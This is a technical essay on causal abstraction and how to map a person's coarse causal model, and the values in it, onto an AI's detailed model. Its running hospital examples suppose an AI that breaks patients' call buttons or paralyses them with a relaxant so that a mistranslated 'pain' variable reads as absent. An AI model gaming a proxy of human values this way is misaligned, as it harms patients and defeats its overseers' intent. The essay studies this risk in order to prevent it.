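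The broken button and the mutation differ in whether the AI can bring them about, which suggests a requirement between ordinary exactness and uniformity. A policy is a rule by which the AI chooses its actions, and each available policy determines a distribution over the fine model's contexts. The AI's influence on variables such as K is represented through their exogenous causes. The requirement is that, for each of these distributions, some coarse distribution makes the transformation exact. This is ordinary exactness if all policies lead to the same distribution, and uniformity if they can lead to every distribution.

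With the person's original equation P = J and not T, and supposing that call buttons break only if the AI interferes with them, the results depend on what the AI can do:

| What the AI can do | Signal map | Report map |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe drugs | passes | passes |
| Prescribe drugs and disable call buttons | passes | fails |
| Prescribe drugs and cause the mutation | fails | fails |

In the first row, the wrong map passes but does no harm, because the pain signal and the report agree in every state the AI can bring about, so both maps give each policy the same expected utility. In the third row, the failure is useful, because an AI that can produce patients who don't respond to painkillers should not rely on the person's belief that treatment works.

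The intermediate requirement also lets us limit the noise. Suppose the person allows for lapses in at most 5% of untreated injuries, and the AI can disable the buttons of 20% of those patients. Under the report map, at least 20% of them would count as free of pain, so the map fails. The signal map passes because its only lapses are the genuine 3%. The test covers every policy available to the AI, so the report map fails even if the AI plans to disable only 1% of the buttons, which would stay within the limit.

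The distributions to test depend on what the AI can find out as well as what it can do. For example, if the AI can discover that the alarm's noise is absent in a particular building, the test should include the distribution for that building. If the AI can become certain of each context it might face, the requirement reduces to a context map defined on those contexts alone. Such a map is always sufficient, and it is much easier to check than a long list of policies. However, limits on how often noise occurs must be tested on the distributions that hold before the AI learns about an individual case, for the reason given earlier.

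*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* gives a version of the intermediate idea, which requires agreement over a set of "relevant environments", meaning distributions over the exogenous variables. However, its formal definition requires agreement for every pairing of a relevant fine distribution with a relevant coarse one. One side of the equation depends only on the fine distribution and the other only on the coarse one, so all the relevant fine distributions would have to give the same coarse result. No change of environment could then alter how many patients are in pain. Beckers and Halpern's wording avoids this flaw by requiring only that each fine distribution have some matching coarse distribution.

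In the experiments, the relevant set consists of all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data. One experiment learns a linear map from images of coloured digits to 64 numbers that describe them, then tests the map on heavily corrupted images. The average error was about 22,200 with a distance of zero, 48 with a distance of 20, and 215 with a distance of about 62. Requiring agreement over too wide a set can therefore make a learned map worse, although the map learned for a single distribution was far worse than either of the others. However, distance from past data is a poor guide to what an AI can do. Many small shifts are beyond anyone's control, but one command may be enough to disable every call button in a hospital, which is a large shift.

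Other work similarly restricts the interventions. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) notes that it may be impossible to heat a gas by giving one molecule an absurdly high velocity and leaving the rest unchanged. It attaches probabilities to the ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. If those probabilities come from how people have acted so far, they may be wrong for an AI, as in the insurance example. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* describes *interchange abstraction*, in which testers set variables only to values that the fine model produces on some input. If none of the inputs involves a broken button, this test can miss the error in the report map.

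A practical drawback of the intermediate requirement is that a pass covers only the actions the AI could take when the map was tested. If a hospital tests the report map while its AI can only prescribe, and later connects the AI to the maintenance system, the result no longer holds, even though the map and the person's model haven't changed.

### States that the AI's model cannot represent

Every version of the requirement, including the uniform one, covers only contexts of the AI's own fine model. Suppose that model has no variable for the blocker and sets R = S. The signal and the report then agree in all of its contexts, so both maps pass under every distribution. But call buttons on the real ward still break, and an AI that uses the report map would count a patient with a broken button as free of pain, even though that map met the requirement.

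Restricting the test to reachable distributions does not help, because the AI must use the same model to predict which contexts its policies lead to. An action it represents as "switch off the ward's power to save energy" may also disable the call buttons, which no variable in the model records. If the AI later adds the missing variable, the single context splits into one with a working button and one with a broken button, and the old test result does not cover the second.

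## Abstractions whose interventions follow from the map between states

The definition of a uniform transformation still lets a modeller choose the intervention map ω freely. Beckers and Halpern give an example in which this freedom hides a missing causal link, and another in which the coarse model contains more detail than the fine one. Their next definition excludes both cases by computing ω from the state map and requiring every coarse state to come from some fine state.

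### Two gaps in the uniform requirement

The first example has two binary variables, which we can read as "the patient gets the medicine" (X1) and "the patient recovers" (X2). In the fine model X2 = X1, so the medicine works, while in the coarse model X2 copies its own exogenous variable, so the medicine does nothing. The state map leaves both variables unchanged. The fine model allows the interventions do(X1=0) and do(X1=1), and the coarse model allows do(X1=0, X2=0) and do(X1=1, X2=1).

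Suppose ω translates "give the medicine" as "give the medicine and make the patient recover", and "withhold the medicine" as "withhold the medicine and make the patient recover". The two models then agree in every context, so the coarse model is a uniform transformation of the fine one. The fine model is also a uniform transformation of the coarse one. Beckers and Halpern object to this because two different models should not each be a higher-level description of the other. For someone translating values, the worse problem is that the test doesn't reveal the person's mistaken belief that the medicine is useless, because ω counts the recovery as part of the intervention.

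Adding the empty intervention to both lists removes the symmetry but does not solve this problem. The model without the link still counts as a summary of the model that has the link, because a context map can always give the two coarse exogenous variables the same value.

The other example builds a coarse model from any fine model by adding a binary variable X* that affects every other variable. The other variables follow the fine model's equations when X* = 1 and any equations whatsoever when X* = 0. The state map copies the fine state and adds X* = 1. Every fine distribution has a matching coarse distribution in which X* = 0 has probability zero, so the coarse model is a uniform transformation of the fine one however it behaves when X* = 0.

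X* could be a guardian spirit that the person believes watches over the hospital. Beckers and Halpern reject the example because the coarse model describes possibilities with no counterpart in the fine one. The carried-over utility would treat the spirit as present in every state, so the spirit would never affect a decision. That is arguably the best an AI can do for such a person.

### Computing the intervention map from the state map

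Beckers and Halpern's rule for translating a fine intervention do(X=x) has three steps:

1. Take every fine state in which X has the value x. The other variables range over all their values, including combinations that the equations never produce.
2. Apply the state map τ to each of these states.
3. Check whether the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which some coarse variables Y have fixed values y and the rest range freely. If it is, the translation is do(Y=y). If it isn't, the intervention has no translation.

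If Rst(x) stands for the set of states compatible with x, the rule is

ω_τ(do(X=x)) = do(Y=y) if τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

An intervention can have at most one translation. The rule gives these results for the painkiller patient under the signal map, where T is (D1 or D2) and P is the pain signal S:

| Fine intervention | Coarse states that remain possible | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| do(D1=1) | those with T = 1 | do(T=1) |
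| do(D1=0, D2=0) | those with T = 0 | do(T=0) |
| do(S=0) | those with P = 0 | do(P=0) |
| do(K=1) | all | ∅ |

In the 99-voter example, the rule translates each advertisement as itself and can also translate an intervention that sets all 33 votes in a group. It cannot translate an intervention that forces only voter 3 to vote yes, because the group's count could then be anything from 1 to 33, which is neither a single value nor the full range from 0 to 33.

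The rule makes a separate condition on the order of interventions unnecessary. If one intervention does everything a second does and more, the fine states compatible with the first are a subset of those compatible with the second. The coarse states they map to are then also a subset, so the first intervention's translation does everything the second's does.

The medicine example now fails. The state map changes nothing, so do(X1=1) and do(X1=0) each translate to themselves. The patient recovers under only one of these interventions in the fine model, but in any single context of the coarse model, X2 has the same value under both.

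### τ-abstraction and strong abstraction

A coarse model is a *τ-abstraction* of a fine one if three conditions hold:

- The state map τ is surjective, so every coarse state comes from at least one fine state.
- There is a surjective context map τ_U for which the two models agree in every fine context and under every allowed intervention, with ω_τ as the intervention map.
- The allowed coarse interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed fine ones.

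Every τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation. The guardian spirit fails the requirement that τ be surjective, because no fine state maps to a state in which the spirit is absent. The unrelated models that passed the earlier tests also fail it, because their state maps send every fine state to a single coarse state. Zennaro's *CausalAbstraction Review*, a set of slides comparing definitions, lists surjectivity among the properties that only some proposals require.

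The modeller still chooses which fine interventions to allow. A *strong abstraction* removes this choice by requiring the models to agree on every fine intervention that has a translation. It also requires every intervention on the coarse model to be the translation of some fine intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues give an example that shows why someone might want the stronger version. The fine model has one variable with four values, which the state map translates into two binary digits. The variable could be a dial with four positions that controls a heater and a lamp, while the person's model has an independent switch for each. This is a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions set the dial, because each position translates to setting both switches. But if the person is told only that the AI turned off the lamp, their model still has the heater equally likely to be on or off, even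 though the AI chose a dial position that also settled the heater. The stronger version excludes this model because no dial position corresponds to switching off the lamp alone.

Even a strong abstraction can reverse the meaning of a word. The earlier map that swapped "well" and "unwell" gives a strong abstraction if the patient's type is exogenous in the fine model, and the rule for deriving ω then translates a sure cure as do(condition = unwell). When ω could be chosen freely, a person could at least stipulate in advance that the cure makes patients well. That isn't possible when ω is derived from the state map, but someone can still compare the derived translations with what the person says about a few familiar actions, and reject the state map if they conflict.

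### Sensible summaries that fail the strong version

Beckers and Halpern themselves think strong abstraction is too strict for some applications. In one example, their fine model contains an object's velocity V, height H and mass M, and the coarse model contains its kinetic energy ½MV² and potential energy 9.81MH. If the mass is set to a positive number m, any combination of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height, so the rule translates do(M=m) as ∅, meaning no intervention. But if the velocity and height are both 1, the energies are m/2 and 9.81m. Without an intervention, the coarse model can't give different energies for each m.

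The two energies are a good summary, and Beckers and Halpern recover a τ-abstraction by allowing only the empty intervention and those that set all three fine variables. One could safely add do(V=0), which stops the object and makes its kinetic energy zero whatever its mass. Their claim that some coarse interventions have no fine counterpart here appears to be a slip, since setting velocity and mass together, for instance, fixes the kinetic energy and leaves the potential energy free. The only problem is that the models disagree on some of the fine interventions that have a translation.

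Coarse variables can also overlap. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 × 100 pixels and a coarse model with two counts, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Fixing the upper count at 3,000 requires setting every pixel in the upper half, including the upper-left quarter, which belongs to both halves. The left count can then take only 2,501 of the 4,501 values compatible with an upper count of 3,000, so no fine intervention translates as setting the upper count to 3,000 and leaving the left count alone.

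The summary is a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions set both counts together. Strictly, we must first delete impossible coarse states, such as 5,000 black pixels in the upper half and none in the left half, to make the state map surjective. A single count of the black pixels in the two halves combined would be a strong abstraction. But a person who cares how many of a town's women and how many of its pensioners are healthy also has two overlapping counts, and replacing them with one total would change what the person values.

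In the last of these examples, three binary variables X1, X2 and X3 each copy an exogenous variable, and the coarse variables are Y1 = X1 or X3 and Y2 = X2 or X3. X1 and X2 could be lamps in two separate rooms, and X3 a floodlight that lights both rooms. Y1 and Y2 then record only which rooms are lit. With the floodlight off, the lamps can still produce all four combinations of lit and dark rooms, so the rule translates do(X3=0) as ∅. But if only the floodlight was on, switching it off makes both rooms dark.

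Beckers and Halpern get a τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that include X3 = 0, so doing nothing is not allowed. The empty coarse intervention then corresponds to switching off the floodlight. This satisfies the definition, but it would mislead a person who reads "no intervention" as "the AI leaves things as they are".

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* gives another reason not to require every coarse intervention. It is unclear what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while keeping its pressure and volume constant. People's everyday models probably contain many such interventions, and a translation of their values shouldn't depend on finding a counterpart for each.

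### When setting one variable counts as doing nothing

The energy and floodlight examples both fail because the rule depends on which coarse values remain possible after an intervention, and an intervention can leave them all possible while changing the value that occurs. Beckers and Halpern use this to show that some summaries are not strong abstractions, but it also affects summaries they regard as unproblematic.

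Consider do(D1=0) for the painkiller patient, with the signal map and the person's original equation P = J and not T. Some fine states with D1 = 0 have D2 = 0 and others have D2 = 1, so T can be 0 or 1. J and S also range freely, so all eight coarse states remain possible, and the rule translates do(D1=0) to ∅.

Suppose an injured patient has received only drug 1. Without intervention, T = 1 and P = 0. Under do(D1=0), the patient is untreated and in pain, so T = 0 and P = 1. The rule translates both cases as the empty intervention in the same coarse context, which can lead to only one coarse state, so the coarse model cannot match the detailed model in both cases. Although the signal map looks like a standard example of a strong abstraction, it does not give one.

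The problem arises when an intervention sets a variable to a value that leaves the coarse variable undetermined. It doesn't arise with do(D1=1), because one drug is enough to make T = 1 whatever the value of the other.

Averages have the same problem if their terms are unbounded. In the model with n causes and m effects from Rubenstein and colleagues, the coarse variables are the average cause and the average effect. Beckers and Halpern write that the derived map is defined only for the interventions on the original list, which set all the causes, all the effects or both. We can check this with two causes:

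1. Suppose someone sets X1 = 5. The average cause is then (5 + X2)/2.
2. For any number c, X2 = 2c − 5 makes this average equal to c. The average can still be any real number.
3. The effects are free as well, so every coarse state remains possible and the rule translates do(X1=5) as ∅.
4. In a context with X1 = 1 and X2 = 3, the average cause is 2 without an intervention and 4 under do(X1=5). No single coarse context gives both values under ∅.

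The derived map is therefore defined for interventions not on the original list, and it translates them wrongly. The model remains a τ-abstraction with its original list, but it isn't a strong abstraction under the literal definition. Beckers and Halpern define constructive abstraction as a special case of strong abstraction, so the model isn't a constructive abstraction either, although they say it is.

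The result also depends on the range of the variables, which hardly seems relevant. If each cause is a dose between 0 and 10, then do(X1=5) restricts the average to values between 2.5 and 7.5. This is not the full range, so the intervention has no translation and causes no problem. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* assumes that every variable has finitely many values, which avoids the problem for averages but not for the two drugs. It describes some fine interventions as only "a partial intervention on a high-level variable", and it uses the list of allowed interventions to exclude those without a translation. But do(D1=0) has a translation, so it stays on the list.

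Jørgensen and colleagues report the same failure for a sum of two normally distributed variables and treat it as a defect of τ-abstraction. In their own approach, an action counts as an intervention on the sum if it changes the sum's distribution. Each term has mean 0 and variance 1, so fixing one at 3 moves the mean of the sum from 0 to 3 and halves its variance. Given that new distribution, the coarse model correctly predicts the variable that depends on the sum.

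### Interventions on complete cells

Later papers mostly avoid the difficulty by restricting the intervention map. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, divide the fine variables into one cell for each coarse variable and a leftover cell for the variables that the summary ignores. They translate an intervention only if it sets every variable in one or more cells and none in the leftover cell.

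For the painkiller patient, the cell for T contains D1 and D2. Setting both to 0 translates as do(T=0), and the other three settings translate as do(T=1). An intervention that sets only D1 is no longer on the list. The signal map now passes with the original equation for pain, and every intervention on the coarse model has a counterpart. The averages pass too, because their original list contains only interventions on complete cells. This doesn't help with the energy, pixel-grid and floodlight examples, because their coarse variables share fine variables and so have no separate cells.

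Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give a reason for the restriction besides avoiding contradictions. They study concepts that a neural network encodes in a block of several numbers. Two networks trained in the same way may encode the same block in different coordinates, so setting one coordinate need not mean the same thing in both. Setting the whole block does mean the same thing, provided the correspondence between blocks and concepts changes with the coordinates. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* also uses complete cells. It describes constructive abstraction mainly by mapping each coarse intervention down to one on the whole corresponding cell, so do(D1=0) doesn't need to be translated.

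After the repair, the test no longer covers some ordinary actions. For example, the restricted map cannot translate a nurse's action of withholding drug 1 while leaving drug 2 alone. An AI will often act on only part of a cell in the same way.

It also removes interventions on the leftover cell, which are a useful check. Beckers and Halpern's rule translates do(K=1), which breaks the call button, as ∅ (no intervention) under both the signal map and the report map. Under that translation the report map fails, as in the earlier test. With complete cells, K belongs to the leftover cell under both maps, so do(K=1) is never tested.

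Keeping the leftover interventions and translating them all as ∅ would be too strict when an ignored variable lies on a causal path between variables that matter. If the AI's model contained a nerve between the injury and the pain signal, blocking the nerve would stop the pain of an untreated patient. The signal map would then fail only because the person had never heard of the nerve.

### How surjectivity can favour the report map

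The context map must be surjective so that every context in the coarse model matches at least one in the fine model. In the painkiller example, this condition can exclude the right state map and keep the wrong one.

Take the person who allows for lapses of pain through the noise term W, so that P = J and not T and not W. Suppose that in the fine model every untreated, injured patient has a pain signal unless somebody intervenes on the signal itself, so pain never lapses. The allowed interventions are the empty intervention and those on complete cells.

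The signal map does not give a τ-abstraction, because its context map is not surjective. In the coarse context with an injury, no treatment and W = 1, the patient is injured, untreated and free of pain. No fine context leads to such a patient without an intervention, so the context map maps no fine context to this coarse one. The state map is surjective, because the fine states include the combination J = 1, D1 = D2 = 0 and S = 0, even though the equations never produce it.

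Under the report map, the two models still agree in every fine context when the context map sets W = K. This context map also reaches all eight coarse contexts, and the models agree under every intervention on complete cells, including those that set R directly. The report map therefore gives a τ-abstraction.

| Person's equation for pain | Requirement | Signal map | Report map |
|---|---|---|---|
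| P = J and not T | τ-abstraction | passes | fails |
| P = J and not T and not W | uniform transformation | passes | passes |
| P = J and not T and not W | τ-abstraction | fails | passes |

An AI that accepted only τ-abstractions and had to choose between these two maps would adopt the report map, which would give it the incentive to break call buttons.

The result doesn't depend on treating W as exogenous. Geiger and colleagues use models without separate contexts, in which W would be an ordinary coarse variable with its own cell. Under the signal map, only R and K are available for that cell. Setting W = 1 for an untreated, injured patient should stop the pain, but no setting of R or K affects the pain signal, so the map fails. Under the report map, the cell for W can contain K, and the map passes. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* starts from a map that must be surjective over exogenous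 and endogenous variables together, so W = 1 would need a counterpart there too.

### False beliefs about chance

Beckers and Halpern's conditions suit a modeller who wants to know whether a coarse model describes a system well. If the model includes lapses of pain that never happen, it is faulty and can reasonably fail the test. When translating values, however, we expect the person's model to be wrong in places, and we want to find out what their words refer to anyway.

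The right map can fail to qualify if the person's model rules out lapses in pain that sometimes happen, because the two models then disagree in the contexts where pain lapses. It can also fail if the person's model allows lapses that never happen, because some coarse contexts then have no counterpart. The signal map gives a τ-abstraction only if the person is right about which lapses are possible, no matter how unlikely they think those lapses are.

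A careful person might include W to allow for causes they don't know about, without believing that pain lapses. Including W is enough for the condition on the context map to rule out the correct translation, whereas someone who dogmatically left W out would get the correct one.

When the person's model includes probabilities, even the original test of exactness can favour the wrong map. Suppose the person thinks that pain lapses in 5% of untreated injuries, and 5% of call buttons are broken, independently of everything else. The report map then reproduces the person's forecasts exactly. Under the signal map, all untreated, injured patients are in pain, where the person expected 95%.

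We could delete W from the person's model if it never equaled 1, but whether it ever does depends on how we translate "pain". Pain never lapses if the word means the signal, but it lapses whenever a button is broken if the word means the report. Nobody can correct the person's belief by comparing the two models alone without first deciding what "pain" refers to.

A better response is to drop the requirement that the context map be surjective. This does little harm when the purpose is to translate values, because the AI evaluates the carried-over utility only in states that its own model can produce, and a coarse context that never occurs doesn't affect that evaluation. Both maps then pass, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as the person's statement that breaking a call button does not relieve pain.

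Requiring the state map to be surjective raises a similar problem. Suppose the person's model also includes the happiness of the ghosts in *The Pointers Problem*, a variable that is 0 or 1, affects nothing and depends on nothing. A surjective state map must use some fine variable to represent it, and K is suitable. With the signal map for pain and K for the ghosts, the models agree in all contexts and under all interventions on complete cells, provided the person's equation for pain has no noise term. In the resulting τ-abstraction, the ghosts are happy whenever the call button is broken, so an AI with the matching utility function would break call buttons to make the ghosts happy.

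Dropping this condition entirely would readmit the maps that send every fine state to the same coarse state. A compromise is to require counterparts only for coarse states the person has good evidence of having encountered. Almost everyone has met people with and without pain, so a map under which nobody is ever in pain would still fail. The ghosts would need no counterpart. But this doesn't fully protect the signal map if the condition extends to contexts, because a person who once saw an untreated, injured patient lying quietly beside a broken call button may sincerely report having seen pain lapse.

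## Which interventions on the human's model must come out right

People have tested some of their causal beliefs many times and others never, so it matters which of those beliefs a definition requires to be correct. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions only as those "that we care about for some reason or other", such as those under our control. For translating values, there are four natural candidates for the allowed interventions on the person's model: all of them, those the person could carry out or has considered, those that correspond to the AI's available actions, and those needed to compare what happened with what would have happened when the person's values depend on that comparison.

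As with exact transformations, if the two models agree on every intervention in one of these lists, the carried-over utility gives a plan the same value it has in the person's own model. The lists differ in which plans this guarantee covers, which wrong maps they rule out, and whether they include requirements that make no sense.

### Every intervention on the person's model

Strong abstraction requires every intervention on the human's model to come out right, including interventions on pain itself. We can see what these add by giving the painkiller patient two more fine variables. The pain signal S triggers a withdrawal reflex, F = S, and keeps the patient awake, A = S. The person has never heard of the reflex but believes that pain keeps people awake, so we add A = P to their model. The *reflex map* takes "pain" to mean F. Unlike the report map, it agrees with the signal map in every context,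 so we can't distinguish the two by choosing contexts. But a muscle relaxant sets F to 0 without changing S. An AI that used the reflex map could paralyse injured patients and count them as free of pain.

The intervention do(P=0) shows that the reflex map is wrong. Under that map, it means stopping the reflex, which leaves an untreated, injured patient awake, but the coarse model predicts that a patient without pain sleeps. Adding noise to the person's equation for wakefulness doesn't fix this. A painkiller would let the same patient sleep, but the painkiller and the relaxant both give P = 0 in the same context, so the coarse model must predict the same wakefulness for both. Under the signal map, do(P=0) means blocking the pain signal, and the patient sleeps as predicted.

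This works only because pain has an effect in the person's model. In the original model, nothing depended on P, so do(P=0) tested nothing. Even with the extra variable, some wrong maps still pass. If the pain signal keeps the patient awake through a second nerve N, a map that takes "pain" to mean N also passes, since blocking N lets the patient sleep. Interventions on P can exclude this map if the person also believes that pain quickens the pulse and the path to the pulse doesn't run through N. The full list identifies what a word means by its causes and effects in the person's model, so it translates "pain" only loosely for a person with few beliefs about pain.

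The full list also includes impossible interventions. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock point out in *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) that nobody can set LDL to 120 mg/dL, HDL to 70 and their total to 180. Nor can anyone independently set weight in pounds and weight in kilograms, or the overlapping pixel counts in the earlier example. If a person's model included weight in both units, it could not be a strong abstraction, however sensible the rest of it was.

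Beckers and colleagues let a modeller add constraints that rule out impossible combinations, but they show that constraints alone are not enough. In their example, a patient suffers heatstroke at 40°C, an equation holds the temperature at 35°C, and a constraint links Celsius to Fahrenheit. Setting the temperature to 104°F then has no solution, because the Celsius equation still gives 35. Any prediction about this intervention is vacuously true, including the prediction that the patient will be fine. They therefore add an operation that disconnects the Celsius variable from its equation, so that the constraint can move it to 40 and the patient gets heatstroke. A definition can thus require only the consistent coarse interventions to come out right, and for each one someone has to specify which linked variables are disconnected from their equations.

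### The person's options and the AI's options

A list limited to interventions the person could carry out contains no impossible demands. The correct map is also less likely to fail on this list than on the full one. People have seen what painkillers do, so if a map makes them wrong about painkillers, the map is probably at fault, whereas if it makes them wrong about something nobody has tried, they may have been mistaken.

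Wrong maps also pass this test. A person who can give painkillers but cannot stop the reflex separately has no intervention that would show that the reflex map is wrong. The guarantee about utility also covers only plans that the person could have carried out without the AI. Adding interventions that the person has only considered helps a little, since people can imagine pain stopping by itself. But people can also imagine impossible interventions, such as lowering total cholesterol while LDL and HDL stay the same, so those would be included again.

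A list of the interventions that the AI's actions translate to fits the purpose better. If the models agree on every intervention in the list, the carried-over utility ranks the AI's plans exactly as the person would after hearing what each plan amounts to in their own terms. The reflex map fails if the AI can give the muscle relaxant and that action translates to do(P=0). If the AI has no such drug and no other way to separate the reflex from the signal, the reflex map passes and does no harm. Every intervention in the list corresponds to a possible action, so none is meaningless. The drawbacks are that the list grows whenever the AI gains an ability, and that some actions have no translation.

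### Comparisons with what would have happened

If a person cares about avoidable pain, do(T=1) must come out right for untreated patients. If they regret an accident, do(J=0) must come out right, even though neither they nor the AI can carry it out once the accident has happened. Judgements of harm rely on similar comparisons. If these interventions come out wrong, the AI may identify exactly which state occurred and still misjudge how bad it was.

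Here the person's model and the fine model have to agree patient by patient, not only on probabilities. In the earlier example, each of two drugs cures the patients of one type. If the person's model instead gives each patient two independent coin flips, one for the response to each drug, then half of the patients recover on either drug in both models, and the person's model is an exact transformation of the fine one. But in the fine model, every patient whom drug 0 doesn't cure would have recovered on drug 1, while in the person's model only half of them would. A person who blames the doctor for avoidable failures would, using their own model, assign half the blame that the facts support. Making the models agree for each patient means using a context map to carry the distribution over.

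This list rules out few wrong maps. The reflex map passes the test for do(T=1), because a painkiller stops the reflex along with the pain. The list can also contain nonsense, since people can care about comparisons that make no sense, such as how they would have felt if they weighed 80 kilograms and 200 pounds at once.

Only the last two lists matter directly for what the AI does. A translation should have to get right what the AI's actions amount to and any comparisons the person's values use. The remaining interventions are still useful for testing the map. For example, testing do(P=0) can expose the reflex map before anyone gives the AI a muscle relaxant. But failing such a test shouldn't automatically disqualify a map, because the person may never have had a reason to get that intervention right.

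### Raising total cholesterol

An intervention can be possible, familiar and on all four lists, and still have no definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation *ambiguous* when the value it sets leaves the underlying causes undetermined. Their main example is total cholesterol, with invented probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease | Risk in a second version |
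|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version, raising total cholesterol from low to medium cuts the risk from 0.4 to 0.1 if the increase is in HDL, and doubles it to 0.8 if the increase is in LDL. A randomised trial of a single diet would not reveal that another diet could have the opposite effect.

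Suppose a person assigns heart disease a utility of −10 and their model contains only total cholesterol and the disease. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently, so 8 out of 11 people with a medium total have it because of high LDL. The average risk of heart disease among people with a medium total is about 0.61. A person who learned the risk from this group would expect a utility of −6.1 from raising a low total to medium and −4 from leaving it low, so they would veto the plan to raise it. If the AI meant to raise HDL, the true expected utility was −1, and the person has vetoed the best option available. As with the inert painkiller, the carried-over utility is correct here, and only the person's check on the plan fails.

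Jørgensen and colleagues use a version with continuous variables, in which LDL and HDL vary independently and the expected disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. Without intervention, the expected score is half of total cholesterol, so the coarse model predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5. But raising LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, and raising HDL by 1 lowers it by 1. Reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes cholesterol, also gives wrong predictions. Raising LDL by 0.5 raises the score by 1, from which the reversed model predicts that the total rises by 1/6, but it rises by 1/2. Under the reading of interventions they use here, no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease is correct. An investigator can discover this by measuring only those two variables, without knowing that LDL and HDL exist, provided that one of the available actions changes LDL and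 HDL in a different proportion.

### When different means are harmless

Ambiguity alone is no obstacle. "Treat the patient" is ambiguous between two drugs, and as long as both work it doesn't matter which one the AI gives. The general condition is that all ways of carrying out a coarse intervention must have the same coarse effects:

if ω(i) = ω(j), then τ(M_fine(u, i)) = τ(M_fine(u, j)) for every context u.

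This follows from requiring agreement in each context, because both sides must then equal the one state that the coarse model reaches. An exact transformation requires only that the two sides have the same distribution.

Xia and Bareinboim state a closely related condition on values, the *abstract invariance condition*. If two fine values count as the same coarse value, their downstream effects must also be the same once translated into coarse values. The two painkillers may leave different residues in the blood, but this matters only if the person's model has a variable for residues.

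Whether the condition holds therefore depends on what else is in the person's model. In the second version of the cholesterol example, each level of total cholesterol gives a single risk of heart disease, so a model with only those two variables satisfies the condition. But Spirtes and Scheines also include a disease that HDL causes, with a risk of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Once the person cares about that disease too, raising total cholesterol to medium again has no definite effect. A person who cares about more things can treat fewer coarse interventions as single actions.

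The second version also depends on a coincidence, since two different combinations of LDL and HDL happen to give a risk of exactly 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines note that this case would be excluded by a standard assumption in causal inference, which rules out independences that hold only for special numerical values. Some summaries don't depend on a coincidence. The two painkillers, for example, have the same effect because the pain signal responds to either. Where no such mechanism exists, we should expect the means to differ at least slightly.

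### Splitting the variable, restricting the means or averaging over them

The most direct remedy is to replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL. The person would have to learn a new distinction but wouldn't have to change their values, because a utility function that depends on the total can compute it from the two parts. Doctors may want to keep the total, because LDL is hard to measure directly and laboratories estimate it partly from the total. The constraints of Beckers and colleagues allow all three variables in one model.

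Splitting can also become impractical. Xie, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Fine-Grained Intervention Effects in High-Level Urban Air Quality Models*, observe that a kerbside and a courtyard in the same grid cell respond differently to the same change in traffic, and no model of a whole city can track every courtyard. They also give a current example of an ambiguous instruction, which is to reduce a city's transport emissions by 20%. The city can do this by keeping goods vehicles out during the morning peak or by cutting emissions across the whole fleet, and the two methods change pollution differently from place to place.

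An instruction like this becomes definite if someone restricts how it can be carried out, for instance by adding "across the whole fleet". For an AI, a person could stipulate that "raise cholesterol" means raising HDL. But people rarely spell out such restrictions. In a thought experiment from Jørgensen and colleagues, researchers pay volunteers to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the volunteers start exercising hard to compensate. They have smoked the cigarettes, but smoking combined with extra exercise isn't what anyone meant by testing the effect of smoking.

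We can capture the unspoken restriction by counting only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, but the result depends on how we measure simplicity. Jørgensen and colleagues describe someone who can walk to any of three places on the left. The walker loses 1 point at the nearest place and earns 1 point at either of the other two. A coarse model predicts that going left earns a point with probability 2/3. If the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, picking a place at random, the model is right. If it is the way with the fewest steps, the walker always goes to the nearest place and loses a point.

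The third remedy is to assume a distribution over the means. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* treats a coarse value as a distribution over the fine values it covers, so setting the coarse variable means drawing the fine value at random from that distribution. In the continuous cholesterol example, the person's prediction of 0.5 is correct for an action that raises LDL and HDL by 0.5 each. This assumption may be reasonable for diets chosen without regard to the difference between LDL and HDL. As in the insurance example, it is a poor one for an AI with a goal, because an AI trying to prevent heart disease would raise only HDL.

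When none of these remedies is available, Spirtes and Scheines suggest giving the whole range of possible effects or answering "can't tell". The framework of Beckers and colleagues can express the range by disconnecting LDL and HDL, setting the total, and checking what holds in every solution and what holds in at least one. For a medium total, the risk is at least 0.1 in every solution and as high as 0.8 in one. An AI usually knows which means it intends to use, so it can be more specific than this. It should state the means when the person can follow the distinction, and give the range when they can't.

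### Whether a model's interventions need a link to real actions

So far, the test has compared one model's interventions with another's. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that interventions must also be linked to actions in the world. An intervention is an operation on a model, so a causal model predicts nothing about actions until someone supplies an *interpretation*, a rule for which actions count as which interventions. A model is *interventionally valid* under an interpretation if it correctly predicts the result of every action that counts as one of its listed interventions.

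Finding a good rule is harder than it sounds. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that all seem reasonable:

- If an action has the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on what other interventions are on the list.
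- An action that creates dependencies which the model's causal graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

For any action that changes something, a rule that meets all four requirements is provably the circular one Sofia used. An interpretation that lets experiments refute a model must therefore violate at least one of them.

Their case against τ-abstraction uses the earlier example of the dial that controls a heater and a lamp. They drop the second requirement and adopt, roughly, the rule that an action counts as setting a variable to a value if it reliably gives the variable that value, whatever else it does. The fine model correctly predicts the result of every turn of the dial, so it is valid. Under this rule, turning the dial to the position that switches both devices off counts as do(lamp = off). The coarse model wrongly gives the heater an even chance of being on after do(lamp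 = off), so it is invalid, even though it is a τ-abstraction of the valid fine model.

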